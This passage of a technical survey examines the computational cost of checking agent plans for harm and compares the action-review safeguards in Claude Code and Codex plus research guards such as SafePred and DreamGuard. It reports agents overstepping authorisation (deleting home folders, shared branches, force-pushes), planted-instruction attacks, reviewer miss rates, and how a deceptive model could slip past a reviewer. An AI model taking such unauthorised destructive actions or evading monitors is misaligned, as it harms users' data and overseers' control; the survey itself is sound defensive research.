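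Here too the checker has to consider combinations. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan that makes an object visible by both turning on a lamp and lighting a candle. Deleting the light from only one action leaves the object visible, so the checker has to delete it from both. But deleting every occurrence doesn't always work. If a plan presses a toggle button twice, deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, whereas deleting only one changes it.

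The check is coNP-complete for much the same reason as do-no-harm. Lindner and colleagues only sketch the hardness proof. In it, the checker deletes effects that trigger outside events, and those events set the variables. Double effect is coNP-complete too. Its other conditions can be checked in polynomial time, and giving the goal a value of 2 ensures the harm does not outweigh it, so the verdict depends on whether the harm was a means.

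### Comparing a plan with all the others

The utilitarian and Asimovian principles are harder to check because the checker has to consider actions the agent never proposed. The best alternative may also be exponentially long. Checking a plan is then as hard as finding one, which is PSPACE-complete.

The proof for the Asimovian principle starts with any planning problem whose goal is a single fact that is false at the start. The absence of that fact counts as a harm, so the plan of doing nothing is impermissible if and only if some plan reaches the goal. A guard that could quickly check even this empty plan could therefore quickly decide whether any given planning problem has a solution. Polynomial memory is enough for the check, because the guard can simulate the plan and then run a planner once for each harm at the end to see whether any plan avoids it.

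For the utilitarian principle, Lindner and colleagues add two bonus facts to a planning problem, each worth 1, and give everything else a value of zero. The agent can obtain the first bonus at any time, but the second only after reaching the original goal. A plan that collects only the first bonus ends in a state worth 1. That is the best possible result unless the agent can reach the original goal and collect both bonuses, for a total of 2.

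Some of this difficulty comes from allowing very long alternatives. Lin and colleagues list the problem of deciding whether a plan of at most $k$ actions exists as PSPACE-complete when $k$ is written in binary. The problem is only NP-complete when $k$ is written as a row of $k$ marks, because the limit then cannot exceed the length of the problem's description. If a guard considered only alternatives of modest length, any better alternative would be a short proof against the agent's plan, and the check would drop to coNP. But the guard would miss longer plans that avoid the harm.

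Comparing two plans is much easier. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write an agent's values as formulas of temporal logic and rank them by priority. In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, then wait, or it can sound a loud horn. Its priorities, from highest to lowest, are never to do anything dangerous, never to annoy anyone, and to arrive, preferably without delay. Both plans are safe, but only the horn annoys people, so asking is better. For an urgent delivery, the designer can rank prompt arrival above not annoying anyone, which makes the horn the better plan. Near an operating theatre the horn is dangerous, so the robot should ask even if the delivery is urgent.

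To compare two plans this way, a program simulates both, evaluates every formula on the results, and finds the highest priority at which they differ. Grandi and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time. But deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether any plan could satisfy all the values at once. A guard can therefore quickly choose the best of a few candidates, but it has no quick general method for confirming that no better plan exists.

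Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, surveys such results across the main schools of moral philosophy and draws the stronger conclusion that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Part of the argument is a count of the questions an agent must ask an oracle that instantly gives the value of any combination of actions. Suppose the agent has $n$ possible actions and can use each at most once. If plans may contain at most two actions, the number of questions grows with $n^2$. If they may contain any number, the agent has to ask about all $2^n - 1$ combinations. If the order of actions matters too, the number of questions grows in proportion to $n!$, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. Four actions then require 64 questions instead of 15, and ten require 9,864,100 instead of 1,023.

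This count applies to an agent that must find the best possible plan. A guard that only needs to rule out certain harms in one plan has a narrower task, and Stenseke's conclusion does not show that such a guard is impossible. But the do-no-harm result shows that even this task can be intractable.

### Harm in a causal model

The do-no-harm principle applies to a whole plan, but a guard may also need to determine whether one particular event harmed someone. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines this kind of harm with a causal model, a set of variables with equations that determine their values. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the checker sets a variable to a different value and recalculates everything that depends on it. One variable represents the outcome for the person concerned. Each outcome has a utility, and the model specifies a default utility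 for comparison.

An event harms the person if all of the following are true:

- The event happened, and the outcome was worse than the default.
- With some alternative in place of the event, the outcome would have been better. In working this out, the checker may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the event meets these conditions by itself.

Holding variables fixed identifies the cause in the folder example. When the folder deletion ran, thesis.tex was already gone, so the folder deletion did not remove it. If the checker holds that fact fixed and takes away the file deletion, the thesis survives. The file deletion therefore caused the loss, even though the folder deletion would have destroyed the thesis a moment later. But the checker also has to search for the right variables to hold fixed, and $k$ variables have $2^k$ subsets.

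Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete. A DP question combines an NP question with a coNP question, and its answer is "yes" only when both answers are "yes". Here the NP question is whether a suitable alternative and a suitable set of fixed variables exist. The coNP question is whether no smaller part of the event meets the conditions. DP-complete problems are at least as hard as anything in NP or coNP, and probably harder. If the event is a single variable, such as one deletion, it has no smaller parts and only the NP question remains.

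Checking for harm is hard because of causation rather than utilities. Halpern had proved that deciding whether one event caused another is DP-complete. Beckers and colleagues turn any question about causation into a question about harm by adding an outcome variable that is worse when the effect occurs. They also analyse how hard it is to calculate the amount of harm. A program can list the possible amounts and repeatedly halve the range, solving an NP-type problem at each step. With 1,000 possible amounts, it needs about ten steps.

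They do not expect these results to be a major obstacle in practice. Many models have only a few variables, and they suspect that larger ones often contain symmetries that shorten the search. A checker can also hold nothing fixed and test only whether the outcome would have been different without the event. This "but-for" test takes polynomial time in the number of possible values of the event, and they consider it sufficient in many cases. In the folder example, however, it would wrongly clear the file deletion, because the thesis would have been lost anyway. A small model is also more plausible for a choice between medical treatments, one of their examples, than for a computer with thousands of files, where each file could need its own variable.

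### Plans that are hard to simulate

In the cases so far, the guard could simulate a plan, or any version of it, in a single pass. It can't do this when the order of actions is not fixed or their effects are uncertain. Even deciding whether a plan reaches its goal can then be hard, without also having to determine what the plan caused.

When several agents share a job, some of their actions may happen in any order, and the plan is safe only if every permitted order is safe. *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (Nebel and Bäckström, 1994) describes a robot with two errands, making a phone call in one room and charging a battery in another. Each errand consists of three actions in a fixed order: go to the room from the hall, do the job, and come back. The two errands can be interleaved freely, so the six actions have 20 possible orders. Most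 of these fail because they require the robot to leave the hall while it is in one of the rooms. Ten actions with no fixed order have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

Nebel and Bäckström prove that verifying such a plan is coNP-complete if actions can have conditional effects. Without conditional effects, it takes only polynomial time, because the checker doesn't have to go through the orders. It looks at each precondition of each action and confirms that:

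- the condition holds at the start or an earlier action makes it true;
- no action that could run either before or after this one makes it false;
- if an earlier action makes it false, another action restores it in time.

Unfortunately, conditional effects are normal on a real computer. Deleting a folder, for example, removes whatever files happen to be in it.

A guard might also have to confirm that a plan follows an approved procedure for each task, as in hierarchical planning, where verification is NP-complete. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that it stays NP-complete even if the actions have no preconditions or effects. Verification is hard because an action could belong to any of several tasks, and the checker has to find an assignment that accounts for all the actions.

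The proof uses the NP-complete problem of choosing at most $k$ points in a network so that every link has a chosen point at at least one end. Each point becomes an action, and the plan contains a fixed number of copies of each action. Each link becomes a task that the agent can complete with the action for the point at either end. Further tasks use up every copy of the actions for all but $k$ points. The tasks fit the plan only if the remaining $k$ points cover every link.

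Checking is much easier when a procedure fixes the order of all its steps. It becomes a parsing problem, like checking the grammar of a computer program, and takes polynomial time. Procedures with variables are harder to check. Lin and colleagues show that verification is PSPACE-hard when, for example, a procedure says how to archive "project X" for any X instead of listing the steps for each project.

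Actions can also have uncertain effects. For example, nobody may be able to tell in advance whether a command will succeed. Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, prove that finding a plan that works whatever happens is EXPSPACE-complete. Such problems can require exponential memory and are harder than anything in PSPACE. But this result applies to finding a plan, not to checking one. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Conformant Planning and Model-Checking of ∃\*∀\* Hyperproperties*, express the search as asking whether there is a plan whose possible runs all reach the goal. A guard already has the plan, so it only has to consider the runs.

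Checking the runs is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a single bad run is a short proof that the plan can fail. A small change to the 3SAT construction shows that it is also coNP-hard. Each $V_i$ now sets its switch to on or off unpredictably, the tests run as before, and a final action deletes the thesis if every test has passed. The thesis is safe in every run only if no choice of values satisfies the clauses.

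Other agents also make a plan's consequences uncertain. In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker define ways to compare plans when an agent does not know what others will do. A cautious agent, for example, compares plans by their worst possible outcomes. If one other agent can choose among five actions at each of ten steps, a single plan has 9,765,625 possible histories.

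Sometimes the guard has to calculate the probability of harm from the known probability of each effect. Suppose a fair coin decides each switch in the same construction. The probability of losing the thesis is then the number of solutions to the 3SAT problem divided by $2^n$. Calculating it exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions, which is #P-complete and which complexity theorists believe is harder than finding one solution. Stenseke reports similar results for Bayesian networks, which represent variables and the probabilities that connect them. Exact calculation is #P-complete, and even approximation is NP-hard in general, but exact calculation takes polynomial time in a simple chain, where each variable depends only on the one before it.

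A guard that only needs to run a plan forward from a known state can estimate the probability of harm by simulating the plan repeatedly with random effects. Ten thousand runs will usually give an estimate within one percentage point of the true value. But if the harm occurs once in a million runs, there is a 99% chance that it will not occur in any of the ten thousand.

Finally, a plan can be a program that decides what to do next from what the agent has learned. Language-model agents work more like this than like a fixed sequence of actions. Behnke and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Lang and Zanuttini on such plans, called "knowledge-based programs". Without loops, verification is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, one level above coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. With loops it is EXPSPACE-complete, and this result, unlike Haslum and Jonsson's, applies to checking. No algorithm can decide for every possible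 program whether it will do harm.

### Complexity by assumption

All the entries below apply to a plan the guard already has. In the rows about principles, values and causal models, effects are certain and the order of actions is fixed.

| What the guard checks or assumes | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | linear time | Lindner and colleagues |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | coNP-complete | Lindner and colleagues |
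| Utilitarian and Asimovian principles | PSPACE-complete | Lindner and colleagues |
| Whether an event harmed someone in a causal model | DP-complete | Beckers and colleagues |
| Which of two plans better fits ranked values | polynomial time | Grandi and colleagues |
| Whether any plan fits ranked values better | PSPACE-complete | Grandi and colleagues |
| Open order, no conditional effects | polynomial time | Nebel and Bäckström |
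| Open order, conditional effects | coNP-complete | Nebel and Bäckström |
| Approved procedure, all steps in fixed order | polynomial time | Behnke and colleagues |
| Approved procedure, order partly open | NP-complete | Behnke and colleagues |
| Approved procedure with variables | PSPACE-hard | Lin and colleagues |
| Uncertain effects, every run must be safe | coNP-complete | 3SAT construction with unpredictable switches |
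| Exact probability of harm | at least as hard as #P-complete problems | 3SAT construction with coin tosses |
| Knowledge-based program without loops | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | Lang and Zanuttini, cited by Behnke and colleagues |
| Knowledge-based program with loops | EXPSPACE-complete | Lang and Zanuttini, cited by Behnke and colleagues |

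## The case for a model that reviews only risky actions

Written rules miss effects that nobody listed, and exact tests of whether a plan causes harm can take exponential time. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the coding agents Claude Code and Codex respectively, hold that a language model can instead judge what a command will probably do and whether the user asked for it, and that this adds little overhead if few of the agent's actions reach the model.

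The disk example has a real counterpart. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that the company's GPT-5.6 model had unexpectedly deleted files. Typically, the model tried to change the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, to set up a temporary folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. Whether such a delete command is harmless depends on the variable's value when the command runs, which the command's text alone does not show. Most of these deletions happened when users had switched off both Codex's sandbox and its automatic reviewer.

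### Which actions skip the review

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how Claude Code decides what needs judgement. In auto mode, each action goes through up to three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own "always allow" rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control, a system such as Git that records earlier versions.
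3. Everything else goes to a language model called the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and file changes outside the project.

The first two tiers are rule checks of the kind Weld and Etzioni favoured, and they take almost no time. But here the rules only determine whether an action needs closer review.

A user's own rules can let risky commands skip review. Someone tired of approving commands may have allowed every command that starts with "python", whatever the script does. Auto mode therefore suspends such broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Even a narrow rule can approve a command with an unforeseen harmful argument, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier. With this setting on, commands that a rule would have approved instantly have to wait for the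 classifier's decision.

### What the classifier decides

The classifier originally used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Its instructions tell it to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action.

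The reviewing model first compares the action with a list of what to block, which had more than twenty entries in the original version. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and interfering with other people's work. Next it looks for exceptions, such as installing a package the project already lists as a requirement. Finally it considers what the user asked for. Some rules, including the one against leaking data, are now absolute. A user can override the others, but only with a specific request. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared project, but "force-push this branch" does.

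This strictness about permission comes from incidents inside Anthropic. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", and the agent also tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The company tuned the classifier mainly for such cases and for honest mistakes about what an action will affect. The same block applies if an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent read, or if the agent is pursuing its own goal.

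In the disk example, the user asked for more free space and never mentioned thesis.tex. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session among the actions the classifier blocks by default, so the classifier should block the deletion. If the user had written "delete thesis.tex", the classifier should let the command through.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. An explanation could mislead the classifier, and a result could contain an attacker's instructions. A shorter input also takes less compute to process. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at handling overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

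The disadvantage is that the classifier cannot check facts. If the agent copies thesis.tex to tape before deleting it, the classifier receives the copy command but not the message reporting whether the copy succeeded. Anthropic has since had Claude Code collect some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code runs a Git status check for such changes and passes the result to the classifier.

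Delegation adds checks. When the agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the classifier reviews the assignment, then the helper's actions under the same rules, and finally the helper's whole record before the main agent receives the report. The assignment and record reviews add two checks per helper, so splitting a job among ten helpers adds twenty reviews even if the total number of actions stays the same.

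### Why two stages cost less than one

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a one-word verdict takes far less computation than a page of reasoning, but it is also less accurate. Auto mode uses both methods. In the first stage, the classifier outputs a single token for "block" or "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage gives the model the same input with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. Because the rest of the prompt is identical, the server can reuse nearly all the computation from the first reading, a technique known as prompt caching.

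Let $c_1$ be the cost of the first stage, $c_2$ the additional cost of the second, and $f$ the share of reviewed actions that the first stage flags. The average cost per reviewed action is

$$c_1 + f \cdot c_2$$

Anthropic found that the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Nearly all real actions are harmless, so $f$ is about 0.085. The company does not publish $c_1$ or $c_2$. If the second stage costs 20 times as much as the first, the average is

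$$c_1 + 0.085 \times 20\,c_1 = 2.7\,c_1$$

Reasoning about every action would take $20\,c_1$ of compute, more than seven times as much. Even so, the second stage accounts for nearly two thirds of the average compute per action in this example, so halving the number of flagged actions would save more than halving the compute used by the first stage.

The value of $f$ is uncertain because Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 tool calls it used to measure $f$ included calls that would have skipped the classifier. If half of them would have skipped it, the first stage flagged 17% of the calls it reviewed, and the average rises to $4.4\,c_1$.

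Skipping some actions reduces the overhead further. If a share $r$ of all actions reaches the classifier, the average overhead per action is $r(c_1 + f c_2)$. With $r = 0.1$ and the earlier figures, that is $0.27\,c_1$, or about a quarter of the overhead of running just the one-token check on every action.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic evaluated the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, overeager actions from its own incidents, and artificial attempts to leak data.

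| Test | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage let through. Clearing flagged actions can reduce false positives, but only at the risk of more misses. The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions the first stage had flagged, and about 11% of the overeager ones.

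Developers could avoid those extra misses by using only the first stage, but few users would tolerate so many wrongful blocks. With a false positive rate of 8.5% and independent errors, a harmless task with 50 reviewed actions would have a 99% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record it. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, and overeager actions that nobody noticed may be harder to catch.

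In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. A more exact calculation of consequences would not have prevented such errors, because the classifier had already identified what the command would do. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

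Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests. In one, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than paid testers did when the same commands appeared in approval prompts. In another, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never had access to some of the attacks in the second round, so the improvement did not come only from learning the examples. Neither test repeated the earlier one with 52 overeager actions, so the 7% does not replace the 17% miss rate found there.

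### A sandbox with a reviewer at its edge

OpenAI instead separates reviewed from unreviewed actions with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the operating system limits which files a program can change and whether it can use the network. The Codex agent normally works inside this sandbox, where by default it can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands, but cannot go online. It has to request approval to do anything beyond these limits.

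Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that answers approval requests in place of the user. They kept the two roles separate because the main agent is trained to finish the task and may treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a single action should run. At launch, it used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort.

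The reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it gets a shortened record of the session that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, but it rarely does. In the disk example, it could look for thesis.tex on the tape before allowing the deletion. The extra information makes the input longer, and that input may contain text planted by an attacker.

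OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the reviewer's policy allows them, while high-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or runs out of time, the action does not run, so an unreliable reviewer blocks the user's work as well as delaying it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the division of work with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

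| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The reviewer examined 720 actions, or 7.2%. If one review cost as much as an average agent step, the guard would add 7.2% to the bill, compared with 100% if it reviewed every action.

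The share depends heavily on the set-up. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the reviewer accounted for far more of the month's 12,092 turns than the models they had chosen. Nobody from OpenAI explained the figure in the thread, and a turn may not correspond to one action. Still, an account with that pattern of use would not see the low cost that the snapshot suggests.

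OpenAI advises customers with too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first. They can add a folder that the agent regularly needs or allow one specific test command. Allowing every command that starts with "python" would also reduce reviews, but would remove much of the protection. In its own set-up, OpenAI (2026) lets Codex view GitHub pull requests and connect to a list of expected websites without approval, but requires approval for unfamiliar websites.

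### Approval and recall at OpenAI

Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's false positives on real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them. The effective approval rate was 99.93% including the actions that never left the sandbox.

For harmful actions they report recall, the share that the reviewer caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate:

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
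|---|---|---|
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Artificial attacks through planted instructions | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The second row covers only attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When the team included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. The team says the reviewer allowed these additional cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. In the MonitoringBench test, a session counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any one action in it, which is easier than rejecting every harmful action.

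Auto-review missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions, and auto mode missed 17% of real ones. Because the test actions differed, these rates don't show that Auto-review is more accurate. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, but it covered only planted instructions. Across 72 scenarios run ten times each, no attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this gap came from the agents rather than the safeguards. Without either safeguard, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

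### Who pays, and how long the user waits

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has since become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, so most users run its classifier unless they opt out. On 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging customers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens.

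Anthropic still counts separate classifier calls towards the customer's usage on Enterprise plans and on accounts that pay for Claude by use, including those through cloud providers. But it is moving the review to its servers, where it happens as part of the agent's own model requests and needs no separate calls. If the server does not review a session, Claude Code goes back to sending its own classifier requests and warns customers who have to pay for them. OpenAI's reviews use extra model calls, and OpenAI warns that these can add to a customer's Codex usage.

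Neither company publishes a latency figure. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, mentions only that there may be a "small impact" on tokens, cost and waiting time. According to the current documentation, each separate check requires a round trip to the server before the action can run. Trębacz and colleagues list added latency among the things OpenAI monitors and acknowledge that Auto-review is somewhat slower than running without a guard, but they do not say by how much.

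In the ten-minute task of 50 actions, five-second reviews of every action would give a latency ratio of about 1.42. Reviewing only 7.2% of actions, the share in OpenAI's snapshot, would add just 18 seconds on average, for a ratio of 1.03. With two-stage review, most reviewed actions wait for a single token, and only flagged ones also wait for the reasoning.

### What the reviewers cannot guarantee

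Both companies warn that their guards make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled OpenAI's guard into approving commands it should have stopped. OpenAI is fixing these cases, but the team does not expect this kind of guard to ever give the firm guarantees that fixed rules can. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

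A reviewer also can't stop an action that never reaches it. If thesis.tex is in the project folder, Codex can delete it inside the sandbox without a review. To limit the damage, OpenAI has Codex recommend this level of access only for folders under version control, and the sandbox prevents the agent from changing the Git history. The user can then recover any version committed to Git, but not work done since the last commit. In Claude Code, a shell command to delete the file would normally go to the classifier, but an edit that ruined the file would not.

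Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for this, including checks on the agent's written reasoning.

In long sessions, Claude Code's classifier can also lose a user's instructions. A user can forbid something in conversation, for example by writing "don't push", and the classifier will enforce it. But the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the session at each check, and Claude Code shortens the record when it grows too long. Anthropic warns that this can remove the instruction, and advises users who need certainty to write a fixed rule.

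Finally, both reviewers judge a command without running it. In the earlier case of the deleted image folder, a language model might guess from the folder's name that thesis.tex needs it. But Claude Code's classifier does not receive the contents of files that the agent has read, and Codex's reviewer would have to open the thesis to confirm this.

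## The case for simulating consequences before acting

The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex judge the next command. Some harms appear only several steps later, so several research teams argued in 2026 that a guard must predict the states an action would lead to before letting it run.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an observed case in which an agent that had to set up Python for a project changed the whole system's Python version instead of creating a separate environment. The command looked like a routine upgrade, and the project's code then ran. But the package manager and other important services depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that develops over several steps, in which an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates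 a public link to it. Each action looks ordinary, but together they publish confidential data.

Prediction is needed more in the Python case, because once the agent has replaced the system's Python, no harmful step remains for a guard to block. In the public link case, a guard that keeps a record of the session can still block the link, since the harmful step hasn't happened yet.

### Predict, judge, revise

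A world model is a model that predicts the state an action would lead to. The table of preconditions and effects in the disk example is a simple one, and it is exact. Nobody has such a table for every shell command or website, so most of these guards have a language model write the prediction as text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey this kind of model and its use in checking actions. Applied to the folder of images that thesis.tex needs, the check has four steps:

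1. The agent proposes to delete the folder.
2. The world model predicts the next state: the disk is below 90% full, the images are gone, and the thesis no longer prints.
3. A judge, which can be a language model or a set of fixed rules, compares this state with the harm constraints.
4. If the state violates a constraint, the guard blocks the deletion and tells the agent why. The agent proposes something else, and the guard checks that too.

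Many designs predict only what an action will change instead of describing the whole state. This saves tokens because a web page can take thousands of them to write out, while one click usually changes only a few elements.

This procedure estimates what will happen if the agent acts, not whether the agent's plan caused a harm.

### How the cost grows with depth

A guard can look further ahead by predicting what the agent might do next and where that would lead. If it considers $b$ candidate actions at every state and follows them for $d$ steps, each real step needs

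$$b + b^2 + \cdots + b^d$$

predictions. With three candidates and three steps, that is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. The following table assumes a task of 20 real steps and an illustrative 0.6 seconds per prediction, with the predictions made one after another.

| Steps ahead | Predictions per real step | Added time over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 36 s |
| 2 | 12 | 144 s |
| 3 | 39 | 468 s |
| 4 | 120 | 24 minutes |
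| 5 | 363 | 73 minutes |

At 0.6 seconds per prediction, checking each of 20 actions once would add 12 seconds. Looking three steps ahead would take 780 predictions and add 468 seconds if they ran one at a time. Running all the predictions at each depth in parallel would cut that delay to 36 seconds, but the developer would still pay for all 780. If the judge is a separate model call, it would add to both the delay and the cost.

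Most of this overhead comes from branching. A guard that follows only the agent's own proposal for three steps needs three predictions per real step. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overhead of branching in other ways. Its agent proposes several actions only when unsure, and discards equivalent proposals. The world model then writes out each multi-step future in a single response instead of making a new call for every step.

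Even a shallow search can be slow. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an agent that proposes up to eight actions, looks one step ahead to predict the result of each, and scores the results for progress and risk before choosing. The agent took 6.72 seconds per step, about 13 times as long as the 0.51 seconds a plain agent took with the same model and hardware.

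The slower agent solved 65.7% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, while the plain agent solved 20.1%. With a single candidate per step, the slower agent still solved 60.4%, so most of the improvement did not depend on comparing alternatives. A memory of earlier attempts also contributed. The test did not measure how many harms the predictions prevented.

### SafePred: one prompt per action

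SafePred avoids branching by having a language model make the whole forecast at once. Before each action, the model receives a description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's current plan, written policies and up to seven recent steps. It predicts what will change on the screen and the action's long-term impact, such as whether it advances the task, creates an obstacle or does something irreversible. It then lists any policies the action would violate and suggests an alternative.

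The guard writes the long-term part as a short description, without simulating a sequence of future states. Chen and colleagues chose this form because detailed forecasts are unreliable when an attacker or a changing web page can alter the situation at any point. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent has to revise both the action and its plan. In one run, an agent was about to enter the placeholder "password" at an administrator prompt. The guard predicted that the password could end up in logs or scripts, and the agent stopped and waited for a person to type the password.

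The tests used an agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with Qwen3-Max as the guard. OS-Harm contains desktop computer tasks, and WASP contains web tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions. HarmonyGuard is a reactive guard, which judges the current state and action without predicting later states.

| Guard | Complied with policy, OS-Harm | Completed task, OS-Harm | Complied with policy, WASP | Completed task, WASP |
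|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These results provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify planted instructions, and therefore all of WASP, as a short-term risk. For long-term risk, they selected 44 OS-Harm tasks in which the agent might, for example, write insecure code or store a password in plain text. The agent complied on 41 of them both without a guardrail and with HarmonyGuard, and on all 44 with SafePred, so SafePred's safety advantage comes from three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test immediate violations.

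SafePred's advantage in completed work is clearer. The agent completed 11 of these 44 tasks (25%) with SafePred, ten with no guard and only three with HarmonyGuard. A general safety prompt also achieved full compliance, but the agent completed only one task. The count of 11 for SafePred comes from subtracting its short-term successes from its total. The published success rate for these tasks, 35%, repeats the overall figure and must be wrong, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35%.

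When the guards only had to label recorded actions as safe or unsafe, prediction made little difference. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. A third guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was right 89.4% of the time and had a lower false positive rate than SafePred (2.5% versus 4.5%).

With SafePred, the agent took 2.96 times as long to run as it did unguarded. With HarmonyGuard, a reactive guard that also calls a large model, it took 2.99 times as long, so forecasting added no more delay than reactive checking in this test. SafePred used 86% more tokens than the unguarded agent, while HarmonyGuard used 19% more.

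To reduce latency, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model, SafePred-8B, on about 1,400 predictions by larger ones. The latency ratio fell only to 2.71. Compliance on OS-Harm dropped to 94% and task success to 23%, barely above the unguarded agent's. These scores may overstate the model's performance, because the training examples came from the same benchmark.

### DreamGuard: prediction without text

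Lin, Yu and colleagues saved far more time by not generating text. In DreamGuard, a language model with four billion parameters turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A much smaller network combines these with a summary of the session so far and predicts the summary that would follow the action. Because the summary has a fixed size, checks do not slow down during a long session.

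The guard computes two scores from the predicted summary. One estimates whether the action would cause immediate harm, and the other whether the session is heading towards harm. To train the second score, Lin, Yu and colleagues labelled the steps before each harmful action, with a target of 1 for the step just before it, about 0.51 for the step before that, and about 0.26 for the one before that. At runtime, the guard averages this score over recent steps so that weak warnings can add up. It stops the agent if either the immediate score or a combination of both scores exceeds a threshold set using harmless sessions.

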